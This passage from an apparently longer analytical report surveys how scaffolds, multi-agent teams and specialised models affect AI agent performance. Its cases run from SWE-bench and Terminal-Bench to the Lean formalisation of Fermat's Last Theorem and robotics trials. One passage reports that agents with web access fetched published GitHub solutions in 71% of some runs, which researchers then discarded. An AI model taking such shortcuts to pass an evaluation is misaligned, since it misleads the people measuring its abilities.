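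A scaffold that helps all models equally raises a, which has the same effect as using a somewhat better model, while one that helps strong models more raises b. The constants therefore have to be estimated from agents with a similar scaffold, and the prediction may fail if the scaffold changes.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicted how general ability would rise over time, then used that to predict agent scores. It made separate forecasts for agents with simple scaffolds and for the best agents because their scores differed so much. According to Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with a better one.

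For the beginning of 2026, they forecast 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best. The first figure was much too low. Claude 4 Opus, released in May 2025, scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, according to results Hu and colleagues collected. The second was somewhat too high, since the best result at the turn of the year was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5.

By autumn 2026, Liu and Han found almost no gap between scaffolds. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% in Claude Code and 93% in mini-SWE-agent. Better models had removed most of the benefit of a good scaffold on this benchmark, contrary to the forecast's assumption that it would last. Developers may also have trained their models on similar problems, and Epoch AI rates the risk that solutions leaked into the training data as high, so the gap may close much more slowly on less familiar work.

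Predicting the order of models is easier than predicting their scores. Starace cites work by Ndzomga (2026) on 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model setups, which found that score predictions got worse when the scaffold changed but the ranking stayed stable. Li and colleagues found a clear exception, in which Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in PI. Both findings can hold if changing the scaffold mostly reorders models that are already close, as those two are.

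### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

People have designed most scaffolds by hand so far, so the measured gains might reflect the designers' skill more than what scaffolding could do. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold while the model stayed fixed. The system picks a scaffold from an archive, has the agent that uses it change the scaffold's code, tests the result on programming problems and adds working versions to the archive. Later rounds can build on any archived version, including ones that didn't score best at the time.

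Over 80 rounds, the score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and began producing several solutions and choosing among them. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the final scaffold also beat the original one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, so the improvement was not specific to one model, at least among models of about the same generation.

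The automated improvement started from a poor scaffold, and other developers had already reached about 62% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by writing scaffolds themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, without an evolved scaffold. The task samples differ, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but 80 rounds of automated improvement seem to have helped about as much as one new model release.

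Later systems use a stronger model to design the scaffold. A process like this produced the scaffolds that let GPT-5.4-mini outperform a plain GPT-5.4. To get some idea of which improvements carry over between models, we can look at Hu and colleagues' tests of five common components, which they added to mini-SWE-agent separately and then together. Better file tools and specialized helper agents gave the largest gains for both Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Compressing the agent's history made both worse, because it removed details needed to write a large program. Adding all five components raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2.

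Those models come from different companies but the same period. There is less reason to expect a scaffold's benefits to last through several generations of models. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier and found that it solved the same number of hard tasks, give or take one. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with the same model. The score didn't improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

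Tailoring a scaffold to each model may help a little. Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some tasks, then tested those choices on others. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the share of perfectly completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and barely changed the average score. They chose among existing scaffolds, so a system that writes a new one for each model might improve results more.

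### Ceilings, budgets and training

Scaffolds look useless on benchmarks where models already score near the maximum. When Claude Opus 5.5 solves 93% of tasks in a minimal scaffold, a better scaffold can add at most 7 points. Benchmarks that are far too hard also hide the benefit of scaffolds, which may be why no scaffold helped DeepSeek V4 Pro much on Terminal-Bench 4. Tests are most informative when a model in a simple loop succeeds about half the time. ProgramBench is close to that for the best open models, and elaborate scaffolds helped there.

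Unequal computing budgets can make a scaffold look better or worse than it is. A scaffold that calls the model more often may do better only because it uses more computation, and a strict limit can stop it before it finishes. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reported a significant rise in scores after an upgrade to the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits. Since all three changed at once, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

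Spending more doesn't reliably help, however. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of Terminal-Bench 4 in the PI scaffold at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. Comparing scaffolds at equal budgets isn't always fair, because a scaffold designed for long runs may need extra computation to show any benefit.

Web access also affects the results. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published solution from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. In a less careful comparison, a scaffold with a good search tool might have seemed to make agents much better at programming.

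A model's training is the hardest confound to remove. If a developer trains a model inside its own product, the model may do well there because it trained with the same tools. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), who found that models tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without such tuning varied far less between scaffolds.

Leading commercial models seem to depend less on their makers' scaffolds. Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never scored highest with Codex. The developers may have trained these models in many scaffolds, which would make the models more adaptable.

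Li and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much training can change such a comparison. A method called Polar uses reinforcement learning to train a model while it works inside an unmodified scaffold. This training raised the same model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's own developer, and by 22.6 points in Codex. Anyone comparing scores from before the training would have attributed much of Codex's disadvantage to the scaffold, although a short further training run was enough to remove it.

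## Whether teams of agents can do what one agent cannot

Most of these tests gave each task to a single agent. A scaffold can also run several agents at once, and if a team could do work that none of its members can do alone, transformative AI might not need a transformative model. Teams are easy to overrate, though, because they tend to use much more computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier report from Anthropic that agents used 15 times more tokens. When a team beats one agent, the extra tokens may explain the win better than the teamwork does, so a fair test gives the team and the single agent the same total token budget.

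### What a team can do with one agent's budget

Suppose one agent has 120,000 tokens to research a company. In a team of four with the same total budget, each agent has 30,000, minus what it uses to communicate with the others. The agents can read different documents at the same time, so the report is ready sooner. Each agent's context can contain only the accounts or only the court filings, which helps because models become less reliable as their input grows. An agent that hasn't seen how another reached its answer can check that answer without following the same line of thought. The agents can also specialise, using different tools, instructions or even models.

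If all four agents are copies of one model, a single agent can reproduce most of this by taking on their roles in turn, as *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* showed. The team's main remaining advantage is that it finishes sooner, which still matters a lot because Cotra's definition of transformative AI depends on how fast the economy grows.

Teams also have costs. One agent has to write down what it found and another has to read it, which takes tokens from both, and the message leaves things out. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains this loss with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If X is the original material, Y is one agent's message about it, and Z is what a second agent concludes from the message alone, then:

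**I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)**

Here I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y carries about X. The second agent can't learn more about the material than the message contains. But the theorem limits the information available to an agent, and models often fail to use all the information they are given. A good summary may still help a model more than a long document that it uses poorly.

Mistakes also spread through messages. If the agent reading the accounts confuses thousands with millions, every agent that relies on its message starts from the wrong figure. A single agent would still have the original table in its context and might notice the error.

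### Six kinds of task at equal budgets

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every design the same tools and prompts, and a matched budget of reasoning tokens that averaged 4,800 per attempt.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to each other directly.

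| Task | One agent | Independent team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% (centralised) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 35% (decentralised) |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 66% (decentralised) |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 35% (independent) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% (hybrid) |
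| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 35% (hybrid) |

Using a team lowered the score by 0.3% on average across all the tasks and designs, but individual results ranged from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can look at the news, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the orchestrator can then combine what they find. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. The centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could easily have done both.

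The small budget made this worse. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team took 44, so the average turn had around 670 tokens in the first case and 110 in the second. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, T, for a team of n agents:

**T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724**

For ten agents, this predicts 157 turns. With 4,800 tokens to share, each turn would get about 31 tokens, or roughly a sentence. They conclude that teams hit a hard limit beyond three or four agents, but that limit depends on the token budget. With a million tokens, each of the 157 turns would get over 6,000.

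They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, based on the records of each run, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of how many more tasks the teams failed. Single agents failed 53% of tasks on average and independent teams failed 63%, about 1.2 times as many. The agents in these teams also couldn't compare or vote on their answers, so they lacked the mechanism that let MAKER complete a million moves without an error.

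Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once one agent can do about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line work. The statistical evidence is weaker than this fit suggests, because the effect behind the threshold was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. Software repair and command-line work also had only 20 tasks each, so a single score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft is much larger than that margin and is probably the most reliable finding.

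The experiment also bears on Ngo's disagreement with Drexler about how capable a coordinator has to be. On web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, in all three companies' model families. That fits Drexler's view that a coordinator can be less capable than the specialists. But in a wider set of mixed teams, the centralised ones scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used the strong model throughout.

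### One agent with several attempts

A team of five agents also gets five chances to find the answer. To test whether cooperation helps, researchers have to compare the team with one agent that makes five separate attempts and takes a vote among its answers. *PACE* (2026) pools comparisons of this kind from earlier studies.

In 360 comparisons with a single agent that had several attempts, teams scored about 5 percentage points lower on average and won only 24% of the time. In 114 comparisons that controlled the amount of reasoning or the number of rounds, they trailed by about 1 point. Among the teams that won, two designs using Llama-3.1-70B beat voting by 1.3 and 2.7 points on a broad test of knowledge, with similar resources. *PACE* also recommends giving any checker to both the team and the single agent, since otherwise the team may win because of the checker.

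*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* found much the same with Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models. On questions that require connecting several facts, one agent did at least as well as the teams when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

These results are persuasive about short questions, where everything relevant fits in one context and separate contexts add little. They're a poor guide to projects that take weeks. Even among the pooled studies, teams did well on financial research that they could divide and badly on software and planning tasks that had to be done in order.

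### Whether better models make better teams

A second agent adds less when the model is stronger. *MECoBench* (2026) tested agents in simulated physical environments and found that a second agent improved most models' performance on work the agents could do in parallel. Weak and middling models gained the most, probably because they had been failing more of the tasks. One model family, InternVL3.5, did clearly worse with a second agent.

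But a stronger model is also better at working with others. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared how eleven models performed alone and when they had to cooperate. The weakest models lost around half of their solo success, and the strongest lost less. Every model lost the most on tasks that required agents to coordinate in space.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates one reason for the loss. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right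 nearly every time.

The weaker models could evidently use the facts once they had them, but they failed to share them or to change the group's mind after an early consensus had formed. Much of the loss therefore came from how the agents worked together, which a better model or procedure might fix. The experiment doesn't test cases with too much material for one agent to take in, where a team should be most useful.

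Larger groups showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had between 10 and 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. As the groups grew, agents merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared program. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code heavily and merged most of its changes.

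All the games were bad, including Sonnet 5's. The interfaces were baffling, and the games ran at unplayable speeds. Giving the agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. Better coordination helped the agents combine their code but didn't help them work out what makes a good game.

Companies can also train models for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that systems that rely on elaborate prompts are unlikely to last. If that's right, skill at cooperating will increasingly come from the base model, as skill at using tools already does.

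### Searching for software flaws

Finding security flaws suits a team better than building a game does, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for flaws. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. Anthropic compared the team with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone.

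With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. However, roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the main directories, in places the separate agents hadn't been looking. Within the main directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

The team was better mainly because it could choose where to search. Its agents also built tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw without being told to. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so using both methods would find more than using either alone. The choice of model also mattered, since a team of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

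### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Mathematics produced much larger projects in 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, which left out many steps that specialists could fill in. Formalising the proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens.

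The agents all ran on the same general-purpose research model, roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, and none was a separately trained specialist. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led the attempt, occasionally told them which theorem to work on next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

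The agents did rely on a lot of earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof, built on Lean's main library of mathematics, and adapted 106 files from two existing projects. They also had an excellent checker in Lean, which rejects any step that doesn't follow, and two other programs verified the finished proof.

An agent can't use Lean to find out that a true statement is useless or will take months to prove, so the agents reviewed each other's plans. They usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned argument after another pointed out an error.

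The first attempts failed. The agents lost track of the project, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes how they duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a shared graph that connects each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on, so any agent can look up what is ready to prove. Anthropic credits the move for the success, so the project is good evidence that a scaffold can determine whether a team finishes.

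This result is weaker evidence that the work needed a team. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, one agent would need almost two years to write the six billion tokens that the team wrote in 11 days. But a single agent with the same graph might eventually have reached the same proof, and without a comparison between the two, speed is the only clear benefit of using a team.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second run with 1,000 agents, one of them the leader. The agents used a general-purpose database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. They reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens, and their version was one-seventh as long.

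This run was about nine times faster than the first, but the larger team explains only part of the speedup. The run needed a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast, which together account for the ninefold difference. The agents ran on a newer model, and Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Any of these could explain the shorter proof.

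Both runs started from a known proof, so the agents didn't have to discover the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But he also told Anthropic that the result was a big step towards automatically formalising the modern mathematical literature.

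### New mathematics on a small budget

Discovering a proof is a different job, and OpenAI's results suggest that it may not take a large team. In August 2026, an internal version of its Astra model solved ten open problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Even at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the Fermat team's six billion tokens would have cost $60,000.

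OpenAI has also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Many copies of a model could produce such a batch by working separately, each on its own problem.

The low cost of the ten solutions is good evidence that finding them didn't take hundreds of agents. It doesn't show that one agent was enough, since $200 could also pay for a few agents working together. These are also only the problems the model solved, and harder ones might still benefit from a team.

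The projects suggest that a strong model can find some new proofs with few resources, and that large teams are most useful for getting through an enormous amount of checkable work. But the projects used different models on different tasks, so this conclusion could easily change. The system view would have much better evidence if a team of agents solved problems that one agent, using the same model and the same number of tokens, could not.

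### Whether ability grows with the number of agents

Genewein and colleagues mainly discuss what might happen after AI reaches human level. They list large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

The number of agents could become large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times more efficient. Multiplied together and rounded down, that is tenfold a year, or ten billion-fold in a decade. People could then run ten billion copies of a model for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are humans. But this route leads to superintelligence only if adding agents makes harder tasks possible, as well as increasing the number of tasks they can do.

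In small teams, adding agents soon stopped helping. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, although that measures efficiency rather than ability. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof show that useful team size is not always limited to about eight.

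One obstacle is that copies make the same mistakes. If n agents each estimate a quantity and r is the average correlation between their errors, averaging the estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

**n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

With a correlation of 0.1, ten agents are worth about five independent agents, a thousand are worth just under ten, and no number is worth more than ten. Nobody has a general figure for the correlation, but Anthropic's experiments suggest it can be high. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group of agents could build anything impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

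The formula applies to averaging, and voting has the same weakness. It matters less when agents divide up the work, as they did for Fermat, because they don't all need to answer the same question. What limits a team then is the work that it can't divide and the time that it spends coordinating. A simple model of the time a project takes is:

**Time = S + W/n + c × n**

Suppose a project has 10 hours of work that must happen in order (S) and 1,000 hours of work that agents can share (W), and each extra agent adds 0.1 hours of coordination time (c). The fastest team has 100 agents and finishes in 30 hours. A team of 1,000 would take 111 hours, most of it spent on coordination. If a better model or a shared database cuts c to 0.001 hours, the fastest team has 1,000 agents and finishes in 12 hours.

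This may be roughly what happened when Prove2Me replaced the agents' improvised methods. Improving coordination further would let teams grow, but in this example no team can finish in less than 10 hours. Scientific research probably involves more work that must be done in sequence than formalising a known proof does. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, ten experiments take ten months, however many agents plan them.

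## Whether general models replace specialised ones

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem were all copies of one general-purpose model. In Drexler's services and the patchwork hypothesis, each field instead has its own models, and their abilities add up. This would be the quickest route to transformative AI only if specialised models reached the necessary level in their fields before a general model did. In programming contests, mathematics and medical examinations, any lead specialised models had was brief. Their leads have lasted longer in biology, driving and robotics, where the work depends less on text.

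### A contest system and its general successor

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system, o1-ioi, with the general reasoning models that came before and after it, o1 and o3. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students, by training o1 further on programming problems and adding a human-designed contest strategy. The later model, o3, did not use that strategy.

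OpenAI split each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. A scoring function ranked the groups. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had, starting with the hardest subtask.

OpenAI also simulated contests on CodeForces, a website where programmers compete for ratings:

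| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, further training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, no contest strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

The hand-built strategy added 407 points, about three times as much as the further training. But o3 scored 510 points higher than the complete system. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant with that lead should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

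The IOI results support the same conclusion. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, while 50 randomly chosen submissions would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. o3 had learned part of the old strategy in training. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs.

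This is good evidence that a general model replaced a specialised system within months, but weaker evidence that it did so because it was general. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and the version it tested on the IOI problems also had more recent training data. Nobody gave a contest specialist the same training budget, and OpenAI doesn't report how o3 would have done with the hand-built strategy added. The specialist also began as o1, so the comparison doesn't test one big training run against a separate small one.

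Part of the gap arose because o1-ioi's strategy for choosing which programs to submit often missed the winning ones among its attempts. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362.14, just enough for gold.

Specialised methods remained in use after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) again combined mass generation, clustering and ranking, and reached gold level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a full pipeline for training language models for programming contests, using synthetic reasoning data, reinforcement learning and repeated refinement of answers. By then, several companies had already claimed gold-level results for proprietary models.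 Specialised pipelines seem most useful for bringing a cheaper or more open model up to a level that the leading models have already reached.

### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of the company's general Gemini model scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had tailored it somewhat, with extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of worked solutions. The problems also change every year, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

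The 2026 results, such as Astra's ten solutions and the Fermat proof, are harder to attribute to skill at taking exams. Lean was essential to the Fermat project but needed no training run, so a general model using a specialised tool did work that might once have seemed to require a specialised model.

The best-known medical comparison is between GPT-4, a general model, and Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without further training it on medicine (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). They chose relevant worked examples for each prompt, had the model reason in steps and took a vote among several answers.

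That comparison gave the general model a scaffold, so it doesn't show which model was better by itself. Examination questions also favour general models, because the answers depend on knowledge that people have written down many times. Reading a scan or deciding when to operate draws on other kinds of data, and a language model may have been trained on far fewer examples of them.

### Nearly 1,200 models for biology

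In a survey, Epoch AI found 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024. About half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, such as drugs. A typical model takes a target on a protein and proposes a molecule that should bind to it. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

These models take little computation to train. Epoch AI has estimates for only a small subset of them, ranging from 1e17 to 1e24 FLOP. The largest biology runs used about a hundredth of the computation of the largest runs for general models. Even if every model in the database had taken 1e24 FLOP, the total would be about 1.2e27 FLOP. Cotra's median for the lowest neural network anchor is 8,000 times that total.

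Many of these models could also exist without the largest general training runs. About one in five of the 1,196 is a tuned version of an earlier model, usually a biological one. The most common base is ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, with 58 descendants. Biology has its own general models and specialised models tuned from them, all on a much smaller scale than the largest general runs.

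Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit these models more than computation does. That would explain why small specialised models are still used. A general model can train on every textbook about proteins without getting much of the laboratory data that links a protein's sequence to its shape, and a larger training run doesn't create more of that data.

However, the survey doesn't show that the specialised models together have broad capabilities. It counts published models, most of them from universities, and doesn't test them against general ones. Even with a thousand models that each predict one property of a molecule, somebody still has to decide which disease to work on, what to measure next and whether a surprising result is an error. The database also includes research agents, some of which can use the narrower models as tools. If an agent makes those decisions, the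 field needs a capable general model as well as the cheap specialised ones.

### Why cars and robots still have their own models

Driverless cars have used specialised systems from the beginning. They have to respond to data from cameras and other sensors within a fraction of a second, using a computer in the car. Waymo's *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) took a more general approach, adapting Gemini to turn camera images directly into a driving plan. Training it on planning, object detection and road mapping together improved all three, which supports the case for general training. But EMMA, a research model, could process only a few images at a time, didn't use laser or radar measurements and took a lot of computation to run. A test of knowledge about driving would not have revealed these limits.

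The same trade-offs appear in robotics, where researchers have now tested both approaches. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and an instruction into robot movements. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot using this model had a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany.

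Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported on general language models controlling a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

It would be a mistake to read this as 96 against 61, because almost everything about the two tests was different:

| | Mercedes-Benz trial | Simulated humanoid |
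|---|---|---|
| Work | Picking metal brackets from bins in the order the line needs them | Ten tasks, from playing a toy piano to loading a washing machine |
| Preparation | A few weeks of further training | Five practice episodes per task, with only the model's notes and code carried forward |
| Setting | Working production lines | Rooms, lighting and task details that change each time |
| Number of attempts | Not disclosed | 100 per model |

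Apptronik, which makes the robot, provides the further training. Its chief executive said that a few weeks of this training brought a marked improvement and that little performance was lost on the real line, according to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

The choice of tasks alone could reverse the comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, so a test of only those three tasks would have given it 100%. The models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes and never finished with any laundry in the machine. Gemini Robotics 2.5's success rate also varies a lot by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

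It also isn't clear whether the 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz refers to single brackets or complete sets of ten. If it refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would get a complete set right only about 66% of the time, so a 96% rate for complete sets would be much more impressive.

### Deciding what to do and moving the arm

When the tasks compared are more similar, specialised models do better at controlling movement. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), general models controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks adapted from the LIBERO benchmark. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks when they chose each movement themselves. Leading specialist policies score above 97% on LIBERO, according to 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026). Berman and colleagues changed the tasks somewhat, but those changes are unlikely to explain such a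 large gap.

The specialists' scores are also weaker evidence of general ability than they appear. 虎嗅网 reports that one specialist scored only 47.4 on a benchmark that requires more varied behaviour, and another succeeded 53.9% of the time on a third benchmark. A high score on a fixed set of scenes may mean that a policy has learned those scenes very well.

Speed is a serious obstacle for general models. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, while language models made one every few seconds. Even when they paused the simulation between decisions to remove this handicap, no model could get the humanoid to stand up from the floor. By November, every model in the Artificial Analysis test could walk a humanoid to a goal without moving a package. These models were newer, but the controls may also have been easier.

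Berman and colleagues then put a general model in charge of a pretrained policy. Together they did much better than the general model alone but worse than the policy alone, because the general model sometimes overrode good movements. This reduced performance much less with the newest models than with older ones. On tasks that the policy couldn't do alone, the strongest general models improved the results.

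新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports another test, which compared general and specialist models directly on RoboColiseum, a simulated robotics platform with 78 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 76% overall, and general models beat the specialist policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four general models lost to a specialist called Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. The account is promotional and doesn't give Paimon's score, so we can't tell how far ahead it was.

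The failures in that test were often physical. GPT-6 Astra could pick up a phone but not line it up with the charger, and pick up a network cable but not plug it in. One model recognised a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it without trouble once the prompt mentioned the handles. The model had lacked a piece of advice, which a scaffold can supply. Better advice was not enough for a bowl, which the model never managed to lift even with a description of the robot's fingers and palm.

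General models can also control robots by writing programs, so they do not have to make every decision in real time. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) finds that general-purpose agents are good enough for manipulation tasks that mostly require planning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in a larger comparison called CaP-X, none of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, though extra computation narrowed the gap.

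*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra chose and handled the right object 90% of the time, against 30% for conventional control software. That software was hand-written, so the result doesn't show how a trained policy would have done. Each episode also cost about $5, which would come to $150 an hour if an episode replaced two minutes of a person's work.

For now, practical systems combine general and specialised models. At Mercedes-Benz, Gemini Robotics ER tracked the whole job while a specialised model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands, which is what general models do worst. But if robots are to do unfamiliar work, the model that plans the work may need the larger training run.

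### One factor behind many scores

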